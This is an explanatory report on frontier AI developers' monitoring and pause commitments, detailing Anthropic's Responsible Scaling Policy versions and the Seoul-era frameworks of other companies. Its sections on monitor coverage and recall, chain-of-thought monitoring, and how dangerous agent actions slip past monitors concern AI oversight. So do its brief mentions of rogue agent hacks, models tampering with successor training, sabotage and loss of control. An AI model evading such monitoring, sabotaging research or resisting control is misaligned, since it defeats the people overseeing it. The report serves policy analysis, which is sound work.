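# Monitoring AI systems and withholding further scaling: what frontier developers have promised and what outsiders can verify

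## What developers monitor, what they withhold, and what it takes to check

Frontier developers, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They say they keep their models safe by monitoring what the models and their users do, and by sometimes withholding a model, which means declining to train, use or release it although they could. A pause or a delay is one form of withholding. Since 2023 the leading developers have put promises of both kinds in writing. Verifying a promise means using evidence beyond the company's own word to establish whether it was kept. This is hard because most of what the developers promise takes place inside the companies, on computers that outsiders never see.

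### From training run to release

Training a frontier model starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. Engineers measure the size of a pretraining run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The run produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. In further training, developers show the model examples of good answers, reward it for completing tasks and teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

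A developer can track a model's abilities from an early stage, for instance by measuring how well it predicts specialised scientific text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the developers' industry body, describes this practice but notes that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model. Before a training run starts, there is no model to test, so a company that withholds the run must rely on a forecast instead of the test results it could use when deciding whether to withhold a release.

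Those results come from tests that take roughly increasing effort. The simplest compares the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe enough. If the new model is clearly stronger, experts identify a skill that would-be attackers need but lack, such as laboratory technique, and test whether the model can supply it. If they find no remaining bottleneck of this kind, the developer can simulate much of an attack from end to end and compare how novices do with and without the model.

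Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often starts before release. Staff use the model to write code or run it as an agent on long tasks in the company's own systems. After release, customers usually access the model through servers the developer controls, so the developer can still monitor, restrict or withdraw it. A developer that publishes the model's weights gives up that control.

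Most monitoring happens in these last two stages. A monitor is a system, often itself an AI model, that reads a model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags what looks dangerous. It may also read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. A misuse classifier is a monitor that detects, and usually blocks, users' attempts to get dangerous help.

Three measures describe a monitor's performance. Coverage is the share of a model's activity that the monitor checks. Recall is the share of dangerous events in the checked activity that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags.

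Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions in a day and that 100 of them are dangerous. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly, a monitor with 90% coverage checks 90 of them, and with 80% recall it flags 72. The other 28 go unnoticed, including ten that the monitor never checked. A false-positive rate of just 0.1% adds about 900 false alarms, so only about 7% of the flags that staff must check point to a real danger. A recall figure published without the coverage figure can therefore make a monitor look much more effective than it is. Developers also have to estimate recall from test cases, because nobody knows how many dangerous actions a monitor has missed in live use.

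### Five things a developer can withhold

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a pause that September, which covered only some of Anthropic's AI training. A developer can withhold five different things, and stopping one does not stop the others.

| What the developer withholds | What can go on meanwhile | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Smaller experiments; use and sale of existing models | Almost nothing |
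| Internal use of a new model | Tests of that model; research with older ones | Almost nothing |
| Use of a model to build its successor | Other internal work; release to customers | Almost nothing |
| General release | All internal use, including work on the successor | Whether the model is on offer |
| Access for particular users | Everyone else's use | The published terms of access |

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes how Anthropic combined four of these in the autumn of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and limited the internal deployment of one model pending more tests. The company would wait 14 days before using a newly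 trained frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to recover part of the lost time. All Claude models already on sale remained available. Anthropic was using the fifth kind too, having announced at launch that month that it would offer Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations, and Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to everyone.

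The length of a pause is a poor guide to its effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Both distributions are very wide, but the shorter pause has the larger estimated effect because it affects the activity that drives progress.

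A developer that withholds a model from release can still use it to build the next one, which may be more dangerous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that staff doubted their companies' internal models could ever be released safely. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, replied that such models are then even less fit to build their successors. If monitors cannot catch a model helping a user make a weapon, he argued, they cannot catch it tampering with the training of the next model. He would bar developers from using a model to build another until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel is right that internal use should not be assumed safe, but he does not address the fact that the public includes people who work hard to defeat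 safeguards, so a model might be safe enough for vetted staff to use but not for release.

### Pausing now, or pausing if

The best-known call to withhold further scaling is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that drew more than 30,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if that did not happen. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit.

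Nine days later, the organisers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they meant only the largest training runs. Other research, and systems already on the market, could continue. They suggested using training compute to measure "more powerful". Neither the letter nor the FAQs explained how to verify the pause, apart from a call for oversight of large pools of computing power. The six months ended on 22 September without a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), signatories discussed what should happen next.

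Four days after that date, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described an alternative. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier. These policies centre on a conditional commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, later gave its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development as needed until it is. The level of ability that triggers the commitment is called the capability threshold. A developer's published policy on thresholds, safeguards and decisions is called its safety framework.

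METR gives the example of a model that could help people make biological weapons. The developer would need one safeguard to prevent users, including its own staff, from getting that help, and another to prevent thieves from taking the weights. Without the first, the developer should not deploy the model, even internally. Without the second, it should secure the weights as well as it can and not develop any more models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

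Nobody can test for this threshold directly, because a direct test would have novices build and release a weapon. Developers therefore give models easier tasks. A model that fails them is probably well short of the threshold, but one that passes may not have reached it. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near.

The people who proposed conditional commitments preferred them to an immediate pause mainly because more people could agree to them. Those who expect dangerous abilities soon might expect such a commitment to bring important safeguards soon, or a halt if these were not ready, while those who think the danger remote might expect it to require little more than some testing. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause at once. But he feared that a campaign for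 a pause would end in a partial one, such as a ban on large training runs that did not stop algorithms from improving or chips from accumulating, and that progress would be unusually fast once the ban lapsed. He hoped that wide agreement on conditions would lead to regulation, which he thought necessary in any event. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had, through her, a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

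One reader replied to him that the compromise conceded too much, because surveys already showed considerable public support for an enforced global pause. METR itself named two other weaknesses. The scheme needs tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms, and in 2023 it was not certain that anyone could build them. Cautious developers might also slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. To address this second problem, METR proposed an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer might continue if it judged the risk from rivals unacceptable and had exhausted other means, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The clause is reasonable, but it makes a breach harder to identify, because the rules may allow a developer to continue past the threshold. The company also runs the tests and can rewrite the policy,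 so METR listed accountability, including checks on rushed policy changes, among the parts of a good policy.

People still disagree about an unconditional pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he wanted to slow down, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and his colleagues favor pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. In the signatories' view, these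 tools did not yet exist. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement they signed, does not call for a pause.

### Four questions and five kinds of evidence

Readers can judge how much a developer's promise to monitor or withhold is worth by asking what the company promised or did, what fact would show a breach, who outside the company can see that fact, and what happens if the company breaks the promise. For example, if a company pledges not to use a certain model internally until a safeguard works, a record of staff using the model before the safeguard worked would show a breach. Ordinarily only the company holds that record, and unless a law or contract applies, the penalty is a loss of reputation.

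Answers to the third question rest on five kinds of evidence, presented below in order of how much they can settle about events inside a company, from least to most.

Anyone can observe whether a model is on sale and how the wording of a published policy has changed. Such facts are hard to dispute but limited in scope. Rojas could confirm from Anthropic's newsroom on 1 December 2026 that the company still listed its latest models, but he could not have learned from any public page whether a training run was under way.

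A company's own statement is more informative because it puts a date and a reason on record, but it cannot establish what the company would otherwise have done. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and reached a natural gap before the next. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if such a public claim were a cover for racing ahead. The risk of being exposed is some reason to believe the statement, but the reply does not address whether the pause was a natural gap.

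A legal penalty for false statements discourages lying, and an authority with powers of investigation can demand the documents behind a claim. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and US securities law penalises listed companies for knowingly misleading investors on matters important to them. However, the account still comes from the company, and the law can penalise only definite claims, such as the date of a training run. A claim to have "appropriate safeguards" is so vague that it could hardly be shown to be false.

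Outsiders given access to a company can report facts that the public could not have found. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei considers embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee, the key step in making promises about pace verifiable, and he compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. These evaluators can assess only the systems they have access to, and information may be removed from the public version of their report at the developer's request. If the access is voluntary, the company can end it.

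Technical proof would convince someone who trusts neither the company nor the evaluator. One possible form is a tamper-resistant record of how much computation a set of chips has performed. If the total were too small for a frontier training run, no such run could have taken place on those chips. The record would not cover chips outside the scheme, and it could not show that a model was safe enough to release. It would also do little to help detect a breach of Anthropic's 14-day rule, because a count of operations does not show whether the work was capabilities research.

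## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from a promise to pause to a conditional delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the safety frameworks, took effect on 19 September 2023, and by July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions. The company promised in the first version to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, but in the ninth it promises a delay only in certain cases, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

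### Version 1.0: no scaling without safeguards

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covered systems, such as a chess program, that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its newest model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

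Each level had two sets of measures. Containment measures, mainly protection of the weights against theft, had to be in place before the company trained a model of that level. Deployment measures had to be in place before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model. Deployment at ASL-3, for example, required that world-class experts attack the system without getting help that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse.

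Under this scheme, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. When it announced the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

Anthropic would check for the trigger by testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model narrowly missed the trigger, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

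If a model triggered a test before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company would write a new one and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the next level, training would stop until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

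Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

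### 2024 and 2025: more room for judgement

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it changed how it would decide whether a model was dangerous. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists the main changes. Anthropic replaced the prescribed tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It doubled the maximum interval between full assessments to six months, and dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

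Anthropic's page of policy updates still lists the lapses the company found when it reviewed the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. The lapses look minor, but Anthropic could identify them because version 1.0 contained numbers and named procedures. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a rule to keep models "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

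A footnote in version 2.0 weakened the promise more directly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes it as an escape clause. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then invest significantly in urging the US government to act. Version 1.0 had let Anthropic relax its rules only if a competitor threatened imminent global catastrophe.

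Anthropic made two smaller updates in 2025. In version 2.1, effective 31 March, it dropped its promise to define each safety level before developing models at the level below. In version 2.2, effective 14 May, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. It reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. Also in May, Anthropic began applying ASL-3 safeguards to its models.

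Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures were adequate, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the pretraining of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. They shared their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees were meant to be financially independent of the company.

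### What replaced the pause in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected the capability thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with human participants might have settled the question, but they took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.

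Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the higher safety levels seemed to need measures no company could take alone. The research institute RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable states was not yet possible. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Williams and Freund report the further justification that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause.

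On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Automating that work was a threshold in the policy, and crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, to acceptable levels. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one for automated research. Anthropic therefore removed a requirement when it was close to applying, though the timing does not prove that the company wanted to avoid it.

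Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The recommendations set thresholds for four kinds of models: those that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, those that help expert teams make new ones, those in a position to sabotage important work, and those that automate research. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer present a "strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

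Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, for a model that dramatically accelerated AI development. Version 3.0 only recommends security of roughly that strength to the industry. Anthropic's own plans are more modest, and consist of ambitious research projects on security and closer monitoring of its own AI development. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, including the misuse classifiers, and promised to maintain or improve them. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic removed radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the policy without explanation.

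Anthropic publishes its goals for better safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is to find weaknesses in its safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. These goals are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic will report on its progress and try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. By 2 April 2026, it had met two goals by launching security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both goals were to start or write something, and it will be harder to judge whether the projects have made the model weights safer.

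### Risk reports and their reviewers

The policy's main new source of evidence is the risk report. Every three to six months, Anthropic must explain how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify continuing. A report covers all publicly released models. It also covers models in internal use if Anthropic decides they pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on, and it must cover any model that does large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic finds such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given competitors' models.

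Anthropic may redact a report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public. The policy requires outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version is so heavily redacted that a reader could not properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable, and its officers, board or Trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy.

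The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation must not depend entirely on the goodwill of AI companies. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how the company treated them. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review but that it was running trials. METR has reviewed reports of this kind.

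Later versions changed the rules on review and disclosure. Since version 3.2, effective 29 April, the Trust has been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, effective 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists. But the company can now limit the complete report to as few as 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 promised it to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The change matters because the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading.

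### When Appendix A requires a delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 also set out how Anthropic would respond to its competitors' progress and safeguards. These commitments are the same in version 3.4, and two of them can require a delay. Both apply only to highly capable models, so whether Anthropic must delay depends partly on how that term is defined.

Under version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, set two alternative tests. The company's models would cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress, so that two years' progress took one. For example, if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

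Version 3.4 made the second test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research, and further acceleration must seem likely. If AI doubled the speed of research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace the same, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up within a year does not establish whether the threshold is crossed, because it concerned well-specified tasks and used a different baseline.

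Once Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, its duties depend on its competitors:

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one can make such an argument | Yes, until its own measures reduce risk at least as much as theirs, as far as it can tell |
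| At least one such competitor cannot make the argument, or the evidence is unclear | No |

Separately, if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, the company must make a significant effort to match it. This duty applies to all its models but does not have to involve a delay.

One careless competitor close behind is therefore enough to release Anthropic from any duty to delay, and so is a lack of evidence about its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often know too little about them to be sure which case applies and will have to use its best judgement. Such uncertainty is likely to be common because companies keep their training plans and safeguards largely secret, and in most uncertain cases the policy lets Anthropic continue.

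Anthropic decides whether these conditions are met. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and the officer and the chief executive make the final decision on the adequacy of a risk report and any resulting development plans. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. Nobody outside the company has to agree. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "a significant lead". Since version 3.1, it has also stated explicitly that it may delay a model when Appendix A does not require it to, so a delay does not by itself show that the conditions were met.

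### A two-month lead under both policies

Suppose Anthropic is training a model that could replace all its researchers. The company cannot produce a convincing safety case, an argument that the model's risks are contained, and expects to need six months to produce one. Its closest competitor is two months behind, does not intend to pause, and cannot produce a safety case either.

Version 1.0 did not require a safety case for every model, but Anthropic expected to require one at ASL-4, the level it had in mind for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic would have had to pause training until it had defined ASL-4 and put the containment measures in place, and keep the model out of use until the deployment measures were ready too. If the pause lasted six months, the competitor would overtake Anthropic after two. The board could still amend the policy, but Anthropic could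 not use the emergency exception merely because it was losing its lead. Under version 2.2, it might have used the escape clause, since a competitor two months away could well count as about to pass the threshold.

Under version 3.4, whether Anthropic must delay depends on whether two months counts as "soon". If it does, Anthropic need not delay, because the competitor is close and has no safety case. If it does not, Anthropic must delay, but only while it believes its lead is significant. The lead would disappear after two months, and Anthropic might decide after one that it was no longer significant. Where the 2023 version required a six-month pause on the same facts, version 3.4 would require a delay of between zero and two months. If the competitor produced a strong safety case in the meantime, Anthropic would have to match the competitor's safeguards before continuing.

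To show a breach of version 1.0, an outsider would need the test results, the state of the safeguards and a record of whether training continued. Anthropic holds all of these, but an auditor could inspect them. Under version 3.4, the auditor would also need to know how advanced and how careful each competitor was, and what Anthropic believed about them at the time. The competitors hold the first kind of evidence, and the second could come only from Anthropic's internal documents. Even with both, the auditor could not prove a breach if Anthropic maintained that two months counted as soon. A risk report might not help, because it is only required to cover models in public or internal use, and this one is still in training.

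### Was the promise ever binding?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

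Defenders of the rewrite add that the policy was always meant to lead to regulation binding every developer, not to make Anthropic stop alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had suggested in his 2024 paper on if-then commitments that early voluntary promises could contain escape clauses. Strong regulation is now unlikely, but the defenders hope that candid public reports will build support for it.

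Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had not described the policy this way. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees told him that it bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it could not give in to temptation later. The critics had expected later versions to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the promise to pause, and some believed that people had relied on that promise when choosing jobs. In their view, a company that can drop a promise once it becomes hard to keep has not made a commitment. They also objected that Anthropic treated the lack of political will as something it could not change, when it could have campaigned for a pause by all developers. Defenders answered that a new kind of policy would inevitably change a lot, and that the critics had offered few specific examples of who had promised what.

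The published text supports the critics' account of what Anthropic had promised. Version 1.0 ruled out using competitors' behaviour as an excuse, except in an extreme emergency. When Anthropic replaced the policy, it described the old one as a commitment to keep risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The 2024 escape clause contradicts that description, but it was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct the impression that the pause was binding.

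To judge whether Anthropic was right to drop the promise, Williams and Freund compare three options it had. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered more transparency. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They particularly welcome the coverage of internal models.

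They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause can expect public outrage and perhaps action by regulators, but it will attract less attention if it admits to high risk in a report and defends deployment anyway. Other developers copied Anthropic's first policy and may now weaken their own without adding any transparency. Anthropic could have limited the damage with firmer promises that would have been only a small burden, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain level of ability.

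Their preference for honesty is reasonable if Anthropic would never have paused. But a condition on release can be useful even if the company never has to stop, because it gives staff a deadline for building the safeguard. Anthropic credits the old policy for its misuse classifiers, which it developed to meet the ASL-3 standard. The Roadmap is meant to create the same pressure, but missing one of its goals does not delay a release.

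### What outsiders can check under version 3.4

Some of the current promises are easy to check. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has published a risk report in the past six months, or graded its progress on the Roadmap. Outsiders can also test some of its ASL-3 protections by trying to get dangerous help from a public model, but they can't test the security of the model's weights. Anthropic would breach its duty to delay if it kept training or deploying a highly capable model while the conditions in Appendix A were met, but outsiders might not see the evidence.

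About once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers do not assess whether Anthropic's decisions were sound, so they might confirm that the right people approved a risk report without checking whether a competitor was really close behind. Employees are better placed to know this, and they can report a suspected breach anonymously. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

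The policy sets no penalty for a breach. If an employee's report proves correct, Anthropic must take proportionate corrective action, and it must promptly tell the board if the breach involves a material safety risk. It may also tell the public but does not have to. Anthropic can change the policy without anyone else's consent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn that Anthropic has dropped a promise until that day.

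## The Seoul promise not to develop unsafe models, and how Google DeepMind, Meta and others wrote it down

Eight months after Anthropic published its first policy, most of its main competitors made a similar promise. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. By 7 February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had 20 signatories.

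Each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model or system if mitigations could not keep its risks below thresholds that the company itself sets. The promise therefore covers training as well as release. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each signatory had to publish a safety framework stating when it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and how it would keep risks below that point. The deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025.

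The signatories thus agreed on what to do about an intolerable risk but not on how to recognise one. If two companies trained equally dangerous models, one could stop and the other continue without either breaking its promise.

### Five frameworks side by side

Four of the largest signatories issued new frameworks in 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) date from April, and xAI's framework (2026) took effect on 30 June. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is undated but had appeared by March 2025.

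Such frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The first is the capability threshold, and the second is the amount of risk the company will accept when it trains or deploys a model. The Seoul promise depends on the second, which the companies describe far less precisely.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Amazon | Microsoft |
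|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a published threshold | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, stealth | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | None; names four areas of risk | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy |
| What the company may have to withhold | Release; for some abilities, high-risk internal use | Development and release | Development, release and use | Release | Development and deployment |
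| Monitoring | Chosen case by case | Cyber misuse; internal use | Filters; monitoring of live products | Filters on inputs and outputs | Abuse by customers |
| Allowance for other companies' models | Yes | None stated | None stated | Compares with existing public tools | Compares with public tools, including open models |
| Who decides | An unnamed "governance function" | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated | Senior leadership | Executive officers or their delegates |
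| What the company promises to publish | No regular report | A report on each frontier release | No test results | Information on safety tests at launch | Test results and risk rating |

### Stopping development, or only release

Amazon made the narrowest promise. It tests its models during training, but if one crosses a threshold and the safeguards are inadequate, Amazon promises only not to deploy it. The company could keep training the model or use it internally. Amazon still describes its framework as consistent with the Seoul commitments it endorsed, which also cover development.

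Some of Amazon's safeguards also depend on how it releases a model. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. The safeguards in Amazon's framework include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, but Amazon cannot enforce these filters on a copy that someone else runs. For such a copy, the promise depends mainly on the tests for dangerous abilities and on safety training that users cannot easily undo.

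Microsoft comes closest to the Seoul wording. If it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will "pause development and deployment" until it can. It tests general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering during pretraining, at two later stages, and before deployment, so it could notice a problem in time to stop a training run. Models that show frontier abilities get deeper tests, and Microsoft rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It must reduce any high or critical risk to medium or low before it deploys the model.

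However, Microsoft has not set a threshold for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It added this danger to its list in February 2026 and is still researching how to test for it. Until it sets a threshold, nobody can say which test result would require a pause on those grounds.

Google DeepMind promises different things for different dangers. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before it releases a model, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. For automated AI research, it must also reduce the risk before high-risk internal deployments, such as using the model to build security infrastructure or to do AI research. Further development depends only on how well Google protects the model's weights. Google recommends a level of security for each threshold,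 but may accept less if it protects the model as well as others protect similar ones.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had the bluntest rule, which was to "Stop" if a model reached the highest risk level, "critical". The change log of the April 2026 version records that "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and that "Do not release", the measure one level down, became "Deploy with mitigations".

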